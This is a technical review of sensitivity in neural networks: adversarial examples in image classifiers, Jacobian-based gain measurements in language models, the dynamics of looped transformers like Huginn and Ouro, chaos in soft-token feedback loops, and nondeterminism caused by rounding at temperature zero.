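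In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion random changes moves the score by even a tenth as much as a change of the same length along w. Suppose w has length 1 and the label changes when the score falls by 1. A change of length 1 directly against w is enough to change the label, but if a researcher tried a thousand random changes of length 10, almost certainly none of them would.

In a network with several layers, the gap between random and aligned changes can compound. If the singular values of a Jacobian are σ₁ to σ_d, with σ₁ the largest, the best-aligned change has a gain of σ₁, while a random one typically has a gain of about

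√((σ₁² + … + σ_d²)/d).

As an example, suppose every layer multiplies differences along one fixed direction by 1.1 and differences along the other 4,095 directions by 0.9.

| Layers | Gain of aligned change | Typical gain of random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.16 | 42 |
| 32 | 21 | 0.33 | 64 |

The random change shrinks for about 20 layers and then starts to grow, because by then much of what remains lies along the growing direction. A random change typically starts with 1/√d of its length along the most sensitive direction, so the ratio cannot exceed √d, or 64 here, at any depth.

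### Images that change a classifier's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong label. They used gradients to search for a change ε to an image I that minimises

loss(f(I + ε), ℓ) + c‖ε‖²,

where f is the classifier, ℓ is a chosen wrong label, and c sets the penalty for larger changes.

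On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0% with a typical size of only 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times larger, made the digits hard to read but left accuracy at 51%. This fits the linear calculation, which gives a factor of 28 for images of 784 pixels. The same chosen change often also caused errors in a network trained on different images, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

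Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a single step based on the gradient can be enough to make a network misclassify an input, and that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. They concluded that the problem arises because networks behave too much like linear functions. A tiny change to one pixel has little effect on the score, but thousands of such changes add up if they all push it in the same direction.

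Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, could enlarge a difference. A layer can enlarge a difference by at most the largest singular value of its weights, because ReLU units and max pooling never increase distances. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product over all eight layers is about 790,000. They cautioned that these are upper bounds. A large bound does not prove that a damaging change exists, although a small enough bound would rule one out.

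Later work found that such products greatly overstate the real gain. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) multiplied the bounds for another version of AlexNet, up to its last convolutional layer, and got 2,510. The largest gain for tiny changes around any of 500 real images was only 1.44. One reason is that the previous layer may be unable to produce the direction a layer stretches most. Another is that ReLU units and max pooling tend to shrink distances.

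In a million random pairs of real images, the distance between hidden states was never more than 0.0073 times the distance between the images, which is about 200 times smaller than the largest local gain. The high gain applies only to very small changes, and its direction varies from image to image. A researcher using pairs of natural inputs would therefore badly underestimate worst-case sensitivity.

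The most sensitive direction for tiny changes was still useful for larger ones. Moving 50 images along it by roughly 1% of each image's length changed their labels. This worked better than most of the 1,000 random directions tried for each image.

Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, calculated tighter bounds for the region around a given input by tracking which units output zero there. Their method gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the label. At the time, its distances for the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 were the largest known. Transformers are harder to bound in this way. According to earlier work cited in *Chaos in reason*, the gain of self-attention has no finite limit when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

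### One image with another's hidden state

An adversarial change can target a hidden state instead of a label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image I_s and an unrelated guide image I_g, and searched for an image I that minimises

‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖²,

where φₖ(I) is the hidden state at layer k. No pixel value could differ from the source's by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered image looked like the source, but its hidden state was close to the guide's.

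Sabour and colleagues targeted a late layer of 4,096 numbers in Caffenet, a network similar to AlexNet. On average, the distance from the altered image's state to the guide's was 12% of the distance from the source's state to the guide's. In 71% of pairs, the altered image's state had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's. Its position relative to nearby natural states was also ordinary. They did not find this for images optimised only to get a wrong label. At earlier layers, the state was still more like the source's, and the resemblance to the guide generally began at the targeted layer.

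A reader trying to identify what caused such a state will probably describe the guide, which is wrong because a person looking at the image sees the source. But treating the state like the guide's usually gives the right prediction of what the network will do next. Of 100 altered images, the network gave 95 the guide's label and none the source's.

If two causes produce exactly the same hidden state at a layer, they can't be told apart from that layer alone, and the rest of an ordinary feed-forward network would produce the same output for both. If the states only nearly match, later layers might enlarge the difference. In a transformer, an exact match at one token position doesn't guarantee the same output, because later layers also use the states at other positions.

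The linear explanation works less well for these images. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the resulting changes left at least 80% of the original distance to the guide. The full search reduced it to 50% or less for most of the layers they tested. The search also worked on untrained networks with random weights, where the average remaining distance at the same late layer was 12% or 26%, depending on how they chose the weights.

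Caffenet's input has 154,587 numbers, so the 4,096 numbers at the late layer cannot distinguish all possible images. But Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's size and how closely they could match its state. The method sometimes failed on hand-drawn characters, low-resolution images, and a network adapted to a narrow set of images.

On average, 54% of the altered images also caused an error in a network other than the one used to make them, though that network usually did not assign the guide's label. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) later developed a version of the attack designed to produce a chosen label in networks whose internals the attacker cannot inspect.

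### Different images with the same scores

A network can also be too invariant, keeping the same answer when the correct answer changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguished this error from excessive sensitivity, where the network's answer changes even though the correct answer stays the same.

To find the second kind, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final vector. Some of the numbers in this vector are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. Each resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes.

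The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, an ordinary classifier, so poor training alone does not explain the problem. A search like the one Sabour and colleagues used also produced near matches in ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

The invertible network's full final vector still contains everything about the image. A reader given the whole vector could describe the second image correctly, but one given only the scores could not tell it from the first. Even the correct description would not predict the label, which depends only on the first image's scores.

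Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the network to prevent it from succeeding, which forces the evidence into the scores. They prove that this method preserves all the information about the label under some changes in the data, provided that the ignored numbers contain none after training.

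Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to errors of excessive invariance, in which the classifier keeps the same answer even though the correct label has changed. For example, if two images with different correct labels are 0.3 apart, a classifier that never changes its answer within 0.4 of either image must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Suppressing small differences is therefore safe only if they are smaller than the differences that matter for the task.

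### Worst-case directions in language models

Measurements of Jacobians from 2026 make it possible to estimate the gap between random and aligned changes in language models. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised how widely each Jacobian spreads its gain over different directions by its effective rank,

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

r ranges from 1, when only one direction has any gain, to d, when all d directions have equal gain. The largest pᵢ is always at least 1/r, so the gain for a random change is typically at most √(r/d) times the largest gain. The table applies this limit to two models with states of 4,096 numbers.

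| Jacobian | Effective rank | Random gain as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer only | 436 | at most 1/3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 6.7 | at most 1/25 |
| OLMo 3 7B, all layers, before training | 326 | at most 1/3.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, all layers, after training | 42 | at most 1/10 |

The share is always at least 1/64 in these models, so over all of Llama's layers it lies between 1/64 and 1/25. A random change would need to be at least 25 times longer than the worst one to have the same effect, as long as both are small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

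Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions in which one layer produced its largest changes aligned little better than chance with those to which the next layer was most sensitive. Successive layers therefore do not simply stretch the same direction, as they do in the example with gains of 1.1 and 0.9. They traced the concentration mainly to non-normality, a property that allows a matrix to enlarge some changes greatly even if all its eigenvalues are small. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, but it turns the change (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). Applying the matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks the change towards zero, but after five applications it is still about three times its original size.

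When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the whole pass rose from 7.1 to 45.4. An analysis that uses only eigenvalues, such as the standard analysis of fixed points, can therefore miss large growth over a limited number of steps.

Other measurements also show gain concentrated in a few directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, from the middle block to the last, and fitted power laws to their singular values. If the second singular value were half the largest, the third one-third of the largest, and so on, a random change in 4,096 dimensions would typically have about 1/50 of the largest gain. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a few directions accounted for most of the gain in an average Jacobian for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and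 the rest had little effect on the output. As with the Jacobian lens, however, an average may be inaccurate for a particular state.

*Chaos in reason* found that a transformer's attention and feed-forward networks enlarged changes, while normalisation and residual connections counteracted this growth.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a few directions in the input vectors were enough to approximate the whole forward computation in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. That result concerns a different matrix, the "detached" Jacobian, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed. This matrix describes how the model builds its output from a given input, but it can miss the effects of an input change that also changes those parts.

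Jacobians are reliable only for small changes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the linear approximation of a single transformer layer had an error of about 5% for the smallest changes tested, and errors from several layers can add up. Finding the most damaging larger change requires searching with the actual network, as Sabour and colleagues did.

Such searches can also help estimate how far to trust an answer. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) applies a series of adversarial changes to a language model's hidden state at each token and records how the token probabilities shift. It uses these shifts and the original probabilities to estimate confidence in the answer. Two answers with equal initial probability can receive different confidence estimates if one changes more easily.

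## Whether repeated loops enlarge small differences

A looped model applies the same block on every pass, so it might stretch the same directions each time. In the open looped models Huginn and Ouro, researchers have mostly found that states converge or keep moving without chaos. Chaos does appear in another kind of loop, where a language model takes its averaged output as its next input.

### How Huginn and Ouro repeat their layers

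Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Its prelude and coda have two layers each, and the shared block R between them has four. The prelude turns the prompt into vectors e. The model then draws a random starting state s₀ and computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

Every pass begins with a matrix that combines e with the current state and ends with a normalisation step that rescales the result. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

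During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random, with a mean of 32. Most draws were below the mean, but a few were far above it. To save memory, they computed gradients through only the last eight passes, so the gradients did not directly measure how a difference in an earlier pass affects the output. They also tried adding noise to the state on every pass, but this did not help in preliminary experiments.

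*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a model that repeats its whole stack of layers. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), the stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. Training used at most four passes through the stack. The first pass starts from the token embeddings instead of a random state, and later passes do not receive the prompt again. Ouro predicts after every pass and is trained to improve all of these predictions, whereas Huginn is trained to improve only the last one.

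Ouro also has an exit gate, which computes a probability λₜ of stopping after pass t. The model stops at the first pass n where

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λₙ)

reaches a chosen threshold. Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the probability over several passes, because otherwise the gate would learn to use all four every time.

The gate can give two nearly identical states different numbers of passes. If the threshold is 0.5, λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.40, the cumulative exit probability after two passes is 0.52 and the model stops. If λ₂ is 0.37 instead, the cumulative probability is 0.496 and the model runs at least one more pass. Running a fixed number of passes removes this source of sensitivity.

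### Convergence from different starting states

Huginn's random starting state carries no information about the prompt, so its effect should disappear. Geiping and colleagues used random starts and fed in the prompt at every loop because earlier work had found that both help a network reach the same final state from any start. They argue that the result would depend on the starting conditions if the prompt entered only once.

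*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) calls a network path independent if, for a given input, it converges to the same limiting behaviour from every starting state. The paper studied equilibrium models, which repeat a block until its output stops changing. With more computation at test time, path-independent networks solved harder problems than those in their training data. This ability improved when training was changed to encourage path independence and declined when training was changed to discourage it.

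Hidden states can converge to an orbit instead of a single point. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn is path independent, but also that some of its states orbit during numerical reasoning. Two runs with different starting states can approach the same orbit, even though both states keep changing.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found less convergence. It tracked Huginn's states for 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task, and none settled. The effective gain was 1.000 ± 0.003 per pass. A gain of 0.997 would leave 91% of a gap after 32 passes, while 1.003 would enlarge it by 10%. Both findings could be right if states from different starts come together in the early passes and the remaining gap then persists.

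Two other studies suggest that Huginn does not enlarge small differences exponentially. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found convergence and an oscillatory instability in Huginn, but no chaos. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, edited Huginn's state along directions linked to particular words, and the edits had an effect only within about two passes. In Ouro, each pass tended to rebuild the original content, so Wang and Reid had to repeat an edit on every remaining pass. These edits test only certain directions, however, and differences in other directions could last longer.

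### How far a converging loop can enlarge a difference

Even a loop that always converges can make the gap between two final states much larger than the gap between the inputs. Suppose that one pass multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c, where c is below 1, if the prompt is the same. Suppose also that a change in the prompt vectors moves the result of one pass by at most L times the size of the change:

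‖R(e, s) − R(e, s′)‖ ≤ c ‖s − s′‖,

‖R(e, s) − R(e′, s)‖ ≤ L ‖e − e′‖.

When the loop runs on the same prompt from two different starting states, the gap between the states after n passes is at most cⁿ times the initial gap. The loop is therefore path independent, meaning that each prompt leads to a single final state regardless of the starting state.

For two prompts and the same starting state, let gₙ be the gap after n passes. Each pass shrinks the existing gap and adds a new contribution from the prompts:

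gₙ₊₁ ≤ c gₙ + L ‖e − e′‖.

Starting from g₀ = 0, the contributions add up to

gₙ ≤ (1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹) L ‖e − e′‖ = (1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c) × L ‖e − e′‖.

As n grows, cⁿ approaches zero, so the final states differ by at most L/(1 − c) times the gap between the prompts. In the simple loop s → cs + Le, they differ by exactly this amount.

| Contraction factor c | Starting gap left after 32 passes | Prompt gap multiplied by, after 32 passes | Prompt gap multiplied by, in the limit |
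|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost none | 2L | 2L |
| 0.9 | at most 3.4% | at most 9.7L | at most 10L |
| 0.99 | at most 72% | at most 27.5L | at most 100L |

If each pass multiplies existing errors by at most c, where c < 1, and rounding adds a new error of at most r, the accumulated error is at most r/(1 − c). In bfloat16, rounding can change a value near 1 by about 0.002. If each pass added an error of that size to the whole state, the accumulated error could reach 0.02 at c = 0.9 and 0.2 at c = 0.99.

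Nobody has shown that Huginn satisfies these conditions for any c below 1. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* measures a gain so close to 1 that the limit would be very large even if Huginn did satisfy them.

The calculation is different for Ouro because the prompt enters only once. If each pass through its stack multiplied the distance between any two states by at most c, with c below 1, then with enough passes every prompt would end in the same state and the output would no longer depend on the prompt. Four passes at c = 0.9 would still leave up to 66% of the original distance, so a loop this short can contract while its output still depends on the prompt.

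### Several attractors

A loop that brings every pair of states closer has only one attractor for each prompt. If a prompt has several attractors, some states between them must move apart. In the one-bit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁), for example, the gain is about 2 at the boundary between the two basins but only 0.17 at the attractors. Anyone who measured the gain only after two runs had settled in different basins would find strong contraction in both and miss the early separation.

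Convergence is also a poor test of whether an answer is correct. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) examined small reasoning networks that update a hidden state repeatedly. Some gave a wrong answer when the state had almost stopped changing, and others gave a correct answer while it was still changing.

### Feeding averaged output back into a language model

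Jones's main experiments use ordinary language models instead of looped ones. The model receives a fixed prompt followed by one input vector x, and computes a score z for every possible next token. At temperature T, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p = softmax(z/T). The next input is the average of all token embeddings e_t, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = Σ p_t e_t.

This average, called a soft token, replaces x, and the loop repeats with the same prompt. This procedure is a simplified version of Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds such averages back instead of individual words. Jones also added a steering vector, a fixed direction with adjustable strength, to the residual stream at a middle layer.

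The derivative of the loop shows how each step changes a small difference:

DF = (1/T) Σ_p J.

A small change δ in the input x moves the last hidden state by Jδ, where J is the network's Jacobian from x to that state. This shifts probability between tokens, which moves the average embedding by (1/T) Σ_p Jδ, where Σ_p is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the probabilities p. If the model uses different vectors for input and output tokens, Σ_p is instead the covariance between the two sets.

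The covariance is largest when the probability is split between tokens with very different embeddings. With two tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, it stretches a small difference by at most p(1 − p) times the squared distance between their embeddings. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. At the same temperature and with the same J, an even split therefore enlarges a small difference about 25 times more than a 99-to-1 split.

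Chaos appeared at intermediate temperatures. At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T is so small that the loop must converge to a single state. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the proof guarantees this only above a temperature of at least 2,700, whereas Jones found chaos without steering only up to about 1.9. At very low temperatures, one token usually has almost all the probability, and Σ_p shrinks faster than 1/T grows. The loop then behaves like one that always feeds back the most likely token, and such a loop must eventually repeat.

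### Chaotic and periodic loops side by side

Jones studied fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. One of the two main maps covers Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at 512 temperatures and 512 steering strengths, with one cell for each combination. A cell counts as chaotic if the largest Lyapunov exponent is above 0.001 per step and the state does not repeat with any period up to 32.

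About 30% of the cells were chaotic. Many bordered periodic cells, where the model's most likely tokens repeated a phrase such as "is it", so a small change in temperature or steering could switch the loop from repetition to chaos. Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in eleven of the fourteen dense models in one set of tests. Larger models were not always more stable. Under steering, 20.8% of the cells in a map of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic.

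At three chaotic cells, the largest Lyapunov exponent was between 0.11 and 0.42 per step, and the next three were between −0.82 and −2.01. Small differences therefore grew along only one direction, and most soon pointed along it.

The gain over one step did not reliably predict the gain over many. In one loop with a period of eight, every step enlarged differences in some direction, by a factor of 1.2 to 21. Over the full eight steps, however, differences in every direction shrank, because later steps reduced the differences that earlier steps had enlarged. Averaging the gain over blocks of 17 to 29 steps gave the correct sign for the Lyapunov exponent in 23 of 24 cells.

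To see whether rounding errors could change the output, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cells twice for 1,500 steps, changing only how the GPU grouped them into batches. The grouping can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. All the calculations used 64-bit arithmetic.

| Result of changing the batch layout | Chaotic cells | Periodic cells |
|---|---|---|
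| States separated by more than 1% | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Most likely tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. At an exponent of 0.3 per step, for example, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to reach 1%. When Jones kept the matrix shapes the same, repeated runs matched exactly in every cell, which supports the view that rounding caused the separation.

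The contrast between chaotic and periodic loops did not appear in bfloat16. The two runs separated within one or two steps at almost every cell, including the periodic ones. Rounding errors in this format are large enough to matter before the loop enlarges them.

A chaotic state can also produce repeating text, so recording only the most likely token at each step can miss changes in the state. On one line of 1,400 temperatures, the state was chaotic at 182, and at 65 of those the most likely token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 measured steps. In the strongest case, the probability of one token in the pattern kept varying between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

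### Basin edges in the soft-token loop

Some settings of the soft-token loop have more than one attractor. For one combination of temperature and steering, Jones proved that two periodic loops exist and attract nearby states. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which strictly bounds rounding errors. One loop repeats "is it" and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". The starting state determines which loop the model reaches.

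At another steering strength, a tiny change in temperature determined which of two loops the state settled into from the same start. Close to the temperature where the outcome switched, the state lingered near an unstable loop between the two basins. Reducing the distance to that temperature by a factor of e (about 2.7) delayed its departure by about 26 steps, so a distance a hundred million times smaller would add about 470 steps. During that time, two runs on opposite sides of the switch look almost identical, although they will end in different loops.

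### Limits of the soft-token evidence

Jones's study is a single-author preprint. AI agents wrote and ran the code and drafted text under Jones's direction, and other AI systems checked the results. Whether a cell is labeled chaotic also depends on how long the loop runs. Of 192 chaotic cells sampled from the 512 × 512 map, 143 did not settle into a repeating cycle within 100,000 steps, while the other 49 eventually did.

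Most of the experiments use one fixed prompt. Jones tested 22 variations of the prompt or starting state on the smallest model and found chaos in 5.9% to 14.9% of each map. But different cells were chaotic for different prompts, and only 3% of cells were chaotic for at least half of the prompts. The prompt therefore seems to affect where chaos occurs more than whether it occurs.

The loop keeps only one soft token at a time, and in this setup Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at one in three of the temperatures tested. With a window of 8 or 16 tokens, it was chaotic at more than four in five. These results do not show that ordinary text generation is chaotic, because there the context keeps growing and the model feeds back individual tokens rather than soft ones.

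Jones tested a growing context with Soft Thinking in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the batch size from 16 prompts to 8 changed the answers to 21% of 256 school mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary written reasoning that always chose the most likely token. When Soft Thinking fed back only the most likely token, 17.6% of the answers still changed. The difference between 17.6% and 21% could be due to chance, so averaging the embeddings is not clearly the cause of the higher rate. Soft Thinking also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, while ordinary written reasoning solved 89%.

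### More passes than in training

Extra passes do not always change a looped model's performance much. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn on school mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. Huginn solved 3.11% with 4 passes, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256. Accuracy changed little between 32 and 256 passes, but such low scores left little room for a decline.

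On a simple digit-carrying task, *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found that Huginn's accuracy fell from 69% with 8 passes to zero with 32 or more, where it gave the same wrong token for every prompt. Since 32 is the average number of passes in Huginn's training, a model can fail within its trained range. The study found no hidden state that settled, even though the answer had become constant, so a stable output does not imply a stable state.

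*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* reduced the problem with a small add-on to the shared block. Training pulled the states after 16 to 128 passes towards the model's own state after 8, without using correct answers. This made extra passes safer, but it did not teach the model to use them for harder problems.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined why longer runs fail. They trained small looped transformers to start from one entity in a knowledge graph and follow a list of relations to another. One model received the input again on every pass, as Huginn does, and made as many passes as the input had tokens. The other received it only once, as Ouro does, and was trained with varying numbers of passes. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens, or up to 11 relations.

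Both models could handle somewhat longer inputs, but their hidden states became less reliable as the chain grew. On 30-token inputs, the model that received its input repeatedly got only 5.5% of the steps from the 12th to the 19th relation right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the answer position with one from the same pass on a matching 20-token input, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the relations, but the longer input had damaged the state it applied them to.

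On inputs with 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.982 after 5 relations to 0.713 after 16 in the model that received its input once. When Liang and colleagues ran part of an earlier state forward by one extra pass, the damage to later entities persisted. In the other model, they found no sustained recovery after a first error.

If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never recovers, it completes 11 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 29 steps about 75% of the time. Accuracy falls faster if errors become more likely later in the chain. A wrong entity can make every later result wrong even if the gap between the hidden states stays the same size, so this failure does not require chaos.

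Some tasks make longer runs easier because later operations erase the differences between states. Liang and colleagues also trained models on the rule "multiply by x, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by M". If M is 10 and x is 5, starting values of 1 and 3 both give 6, so the model no longer needs to distinguish them. This cannot happen when M is prime, unless x is a multiple of M. The model that repeatedly received its input handled longer inputs for all five composite values of M tested, but for only one of the three primes.

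An entity can also remain readable after the model can no longer use it. In the model that received its input once, the logit lens still identified one intermediate entity in 96.9% of cases after extra passes, but the score for correctly applying the next relation fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the state restored the score to 0.698, and subtracting the same direction from a fresh state reduced it to 0.031. A probe for the entity could therefore give the same label to usable and unusable states.

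## Whether written words stop small differences from growing

In Jones's soft-token loop, the model feeds back an average over many possible tokens, so two slightly different states usually produce slightly different inputs. In ordinary text generation, the model picks one token and feeds only that token into the next pass. This removes most small differences from the next input, but turns a few into large ones when they change which token is picked. Some small differences also survive because the model stores vectors from the earlier text and reads them later.

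### What a token keeps and what it drops

At temperature zero, a model picks the token with the highest score and feeds that token's vector into the next pass. The vector is the same whichever hidden state led to the choice. Suppose that, for three equally spaced hidden states, the score for "quiet" minus the score for "dark" is 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01. The first two states lead to the same next input. The third leads to the vector for "dark", which may be far from the one for "quiet". The gain of the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere but has no upper limit at the boundary between two tokens.

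The model in *Chaos in reason* has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2, bits. Each hidden state has 1,536 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, so a token passes on less than a thousandth as many bits as the hidden state holds.

### What the cache carries forward

Attention gives small differences a second route into later passes. At each layer, the model turns the state at every position into two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use to find and read information there. It caches these vectors to avoid recomputing them. If two runs start from slightly different prompts and then write the same words, their new inputs match, but every later pass also reads from caches that differ.

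This second route has a limited length. A position reads from earlier positions at the same layer, and the result goes into the next layer up, so a difference climbs at least one layer each time it moves to a later position. In a model with 28 layers, it passes through at most 28 layers before it reaches a choice of token. At a gain of 1.1 per layer, it would grow about 14-fold. A longer text adds routes but does not raise the 28-layer limit, so the difference cannot keep compounding from word to word unless it changes a word. In a looped model with a separate cache for each pass, every pass raises the limit.

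### Small changes to a prompt

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek studied both routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They added a random change of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's token vectors and let the model write at temperature zero. A much larger change would have altered the first word, and a much smaller one would have been lost in rounding, since neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The changes they used are close enough to this limit that rounding may explain part of the result.

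In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same words. While the words matched, the distance between the runs' hidden states sometimes shrank, and the estimated Lyapunov exponent was negative. Once the words differed, the exponent became positive and the distance rose quickly until it levelled off. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca and colleagues say the pattern prevents a robust overall estimate of the exponent. They also count the tokens until the first differing word, a measure that does not depend on a fitted curve.

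They then limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the change in the prompt could not spread and the runs never separated. With very small windows, the runs separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never separated, because the identical words that both runs had written pushed the changed prompt out of the window. The usual delayed separation returned only when the window was large enough to keep the prompt inside it. This is good evidence that attention to the prompt maintains the difference between the runs, and that identical words can erase it once the prompt is outside the window.

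### Which parts of a block enlarge changes

Jaca and colleagues also computed the Jacobian of each part of a transformer block. The MLP's largest gain was above 1 in every layer. Its average squared gain over random directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers, so it usually enlarges typical changes as well as worst-case ones.

A small change alters both the content that attention reads and the weight that attention gives each position. Attention takes a weighted average of the content, so the first effect at any one position cannot exceed the gain of the fixed matrices involved. The second effect depends on the states themselves and has no such limit. It would vanish if attention put all its weight on a single token, but the weights stayed well spread throughout. The largest gain of attention over the whole text was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of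 the number of tokens.

Normalisation divides a state by S, the root mean square of its numbers. It also divides a small change in the state by S, and removes the part of the change that points along the state. By Jaca and colleagues' formula, normalisation doubles the rest of the change when S is 0.5, so their description of it as damping holds when S is above 1 but not in general.

Although the abstract groups residual connections with normalisation, the detailed analysis shows that they preserve changes, including the component that normalisation removed.

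Over a whole pass, a small change grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers, and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, a change that started twice as large stayed twice as large, the proportional response expected inside a stable region. Measurements within single passes of Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, gave similar results.

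### Whether "chaos" is the right word

In a chaotic system, even arbitrarily small differences grow exponentially. A language model that writes a text of fixed length at temperature zero is not chaotic in this sense. Unless two tokens tie exactly for the highest score, a small enough change alters none of the words. The difference can then travel only through the cache, where the number of layers limits its growth.

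A second, weaker objection is that a limited window and a finite vocabulary allow only a finite number of different texts, so at temperature zero the model must eventually repeat itself, which a chaotic system never does. But any simulation on a digital computer, including one of the logistic map, also has a finite number of states, and there are far too many possible windows here for repetition to be inevitable in practice.

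In response to the first objection, Jaca and colleagues argue that chaotic systems with discrete states also separate in jumps. As further signs of chaos, they point out that the model's states return near earlier ones for short stretches before moving away, and that the last layer's states occupy far fewer dimensions than random vectors do. Neither sign is specific to chaos. Some of the repeating patterns came from lists and other regular formats in the text, and the estimated dimension depended on the distance measure. Jaca and colleagues treat exponents and dimensions as tools for comparison rather than precise values, and they tested text generation in only one model.

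The time until the first differing word could help show whether the difference in the cache grows. If the difference stays about the same size and lowers the leading token's margin by 0.001 at every position, Mabrok's measurements of these margins suggest that it would change about one word in 1,000. A difference ten times smaller would change one in 10,000, so the runs would produce the same words for about ten times as long. If the difference instead grew by a factor of 1.1 per token, starting ten times smaller would delay the first differing word by only about 24 tokens. The perturbations in the main experiments differed in size by at most a factor of two, a narrow range for telling these cases apart. However, the distances shrank before the first differing word, which fits a constant difference better than a growing one.

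### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Two runs on the same prompt can diverge because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounding, as in Jones's test of different batch layouts. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He traced most of the variation in model services' outputs to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch changes with demand, so the same request can produce slightly different hidden states at different times.

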